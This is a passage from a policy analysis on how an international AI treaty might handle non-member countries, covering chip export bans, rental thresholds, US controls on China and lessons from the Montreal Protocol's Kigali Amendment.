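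This check works if someone meters the chips, and it catches only large discrepancies. Exempt work should therefore run on separate chips at a few monitored sites. The inconvenience to researchers would help to deter false claims. Similarly, the loss of Multilateral Fund money seems to have deterred Senegal from using Kigali's exemption. If an AI exemption brought resident inspectors and a fee, laboratories would have less reason to call ordinary work medical.

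### Proposals for countries that stay out

Some published proposals would deny chips to non-members, as Kigali will deny them HFCs from 2033. Scher and colleagues would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would control exports of these chips and the machines that make them. They could impose sanctions on a non-member that built dangerous AI and, as a last resort, disrupt its work by other means. The Montreal Protocol's members have never gone further than restricting trade.

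Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining export controls with limits on how many chips manufacturers may make. They would also have sellers check customers' identities, so that a buyer in a member country could not act for an outsider.

Renting gets less attention in the proposals. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. A complete ban on renting may be unwise, because a company in a non-member country that can't rent chips has more reason to buy smuggled ones and use them without monitoring. When a company rents chips in a monitored data centre, inspectors can see the work and stop it. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders but still rent them computing power for supervised work below the training limit.

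Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a different test in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose AI laws and enforcement met agreed standards. Members could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to import goods from them that were made using AI. Existing systems for aviation safety and for combating money laundering work in a similar way.

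Certification has an advantage over counting signatures, because a country that signs and then does nothing would lose access. It might also suit Taiwan, since an inspector could assess its laws without deciding whether it is a state. The import ban is much less practical. Customs officers could not identify goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, and they would be even less able to tell whether a factory had used an unapproved AI model to design its products.

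Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies more on the hardware. He would build limits on computation into the chips, for both training and running models, and enforce them through the few companies that make the chips. These limits would work in any country, so members might be able to sell such chips to non-members without enabling them to train a banned model. The idea depends on limits that owners can't remove, and it would not affect the millions of chips already sold.

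No proposal could cut outsiders off from AI altogether, because many developers have published their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. A ban on AI services would therefore hurt ordinary users in small countries more than a government trying to build advanced AI.

### US controls and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed its policy many times. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. That is almost twice the estimated number of smuggled chips. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said it stopped H200 shipments to China.

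The November rule extends the controls to renting. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around the export restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or the countries under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

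TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H100s

A Chinese company can still rent 750 H100s in one place without triggering the rule, and could perform 10²⁴ operations on them in just over 15 days. The rule counts data centres together only if they share work. The threshold suits a government that wants to slow a rival's largest projects, but it would be about 47 times too high for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

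Congress may go further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three bills into the yearly defence package, according to people who spoke to Eastland. They were not yet law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.
- The Chip Security Act would require the location checks described above.
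- The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools, and would let Washington impose the controls itself if talks failed.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over the renting of AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

China also makes its own chips. Huawei designs them, and SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, makes them without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since. The Match Act is meant to slow Chinese production. ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

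The United States and China are discussing AI during a dispute over chips. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule. China could restrict exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need, as it has before. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

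### Whether a ban would bring countries in

A country that stays outside the Kigali Amendment gains little beyond cheap refrigerant. If most countries stopped training larger AI models, one that carried on could end up with the most capable AI in the world. The gain from staying out also grows as more countries join, because fewer competitors remain.

In Barrett's model of 100 identical countries, a trade ban made joining the better choice once 60 other countries were in. If staying out also brought a lead in AI worth $0.1 million a year for every country that had joined and stopped, the threshold would rise to 80. If the lead were worth $0.2 million for every member, no number of members would be enough, because the gain from staying out would grow as fast as the loss from the trade ban.

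Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that an outsider needs chips to gain a lead, so refusing to sell them would penalise the outsider and also remove much of what it could gain by staying out. A ban on refrigerant sales could not do both. A country with no chip factory and few chips could not build frontier AI whether it signed or not, and by signing it would regain access to inspected computing power. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country. They compare their plan to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and promises them the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

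Critics' best argument also comes from the nuclear comparison. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty but did acquire nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Scher and colleagues accept that one such failure would be too many in AI. A ban also takes time to work. An outsider that bought 100,000 H100s before the ban could train a very large model within months, whereas a country cut off from HFCs would start to run short as its machines leaked. A chip ban would therefore have to begin before the limits on training or on the same day, not years later as under Kigali.

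A ban can't work unless the main suppliers join, and for AI these include China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that attribute 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. If each matched an H100, together they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about ten days. An agreement among the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could deny China new chips, but these countries already do much of that, and it has not stopped Chinese companies from training advanced models. Barnett thinks pressure might be enough to manage a few non-complying states, but that a large number of untracked chips in such states could make tracking infeasible.

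Existing US controls could help bring China into a deal, since Washington can offer renewed access to Nvidia's chips. Every new restriction increases what China would gain. But a Chinese leader could reasonably doubt that a promise of chips would survive the next Congress. Washington agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, and within a year Congress was preparing tighter limits on chip sales to China. Washington also announced and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in under two years without ever enforcing it.

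The controls are also poorly suited to a treaty because they apply to companies based on where their headquarters are. A Chinese company that accepted every proposed safety limit would still be unable to buy the chips. Each year of denial gives China more reason to build its own chip factories, which would eventually make the threat of exclusion worthless. Defenders of the controls reply that China would want its own industry anyway, and that slowing its progress keeps the American lead and leaves more time for a deal. They are probably right that China would not have relied on foreign chips for ever. But the controls will encourage China to sign a treaty only if Washington says in advance which limits and inspections China must accept to have them lifted.
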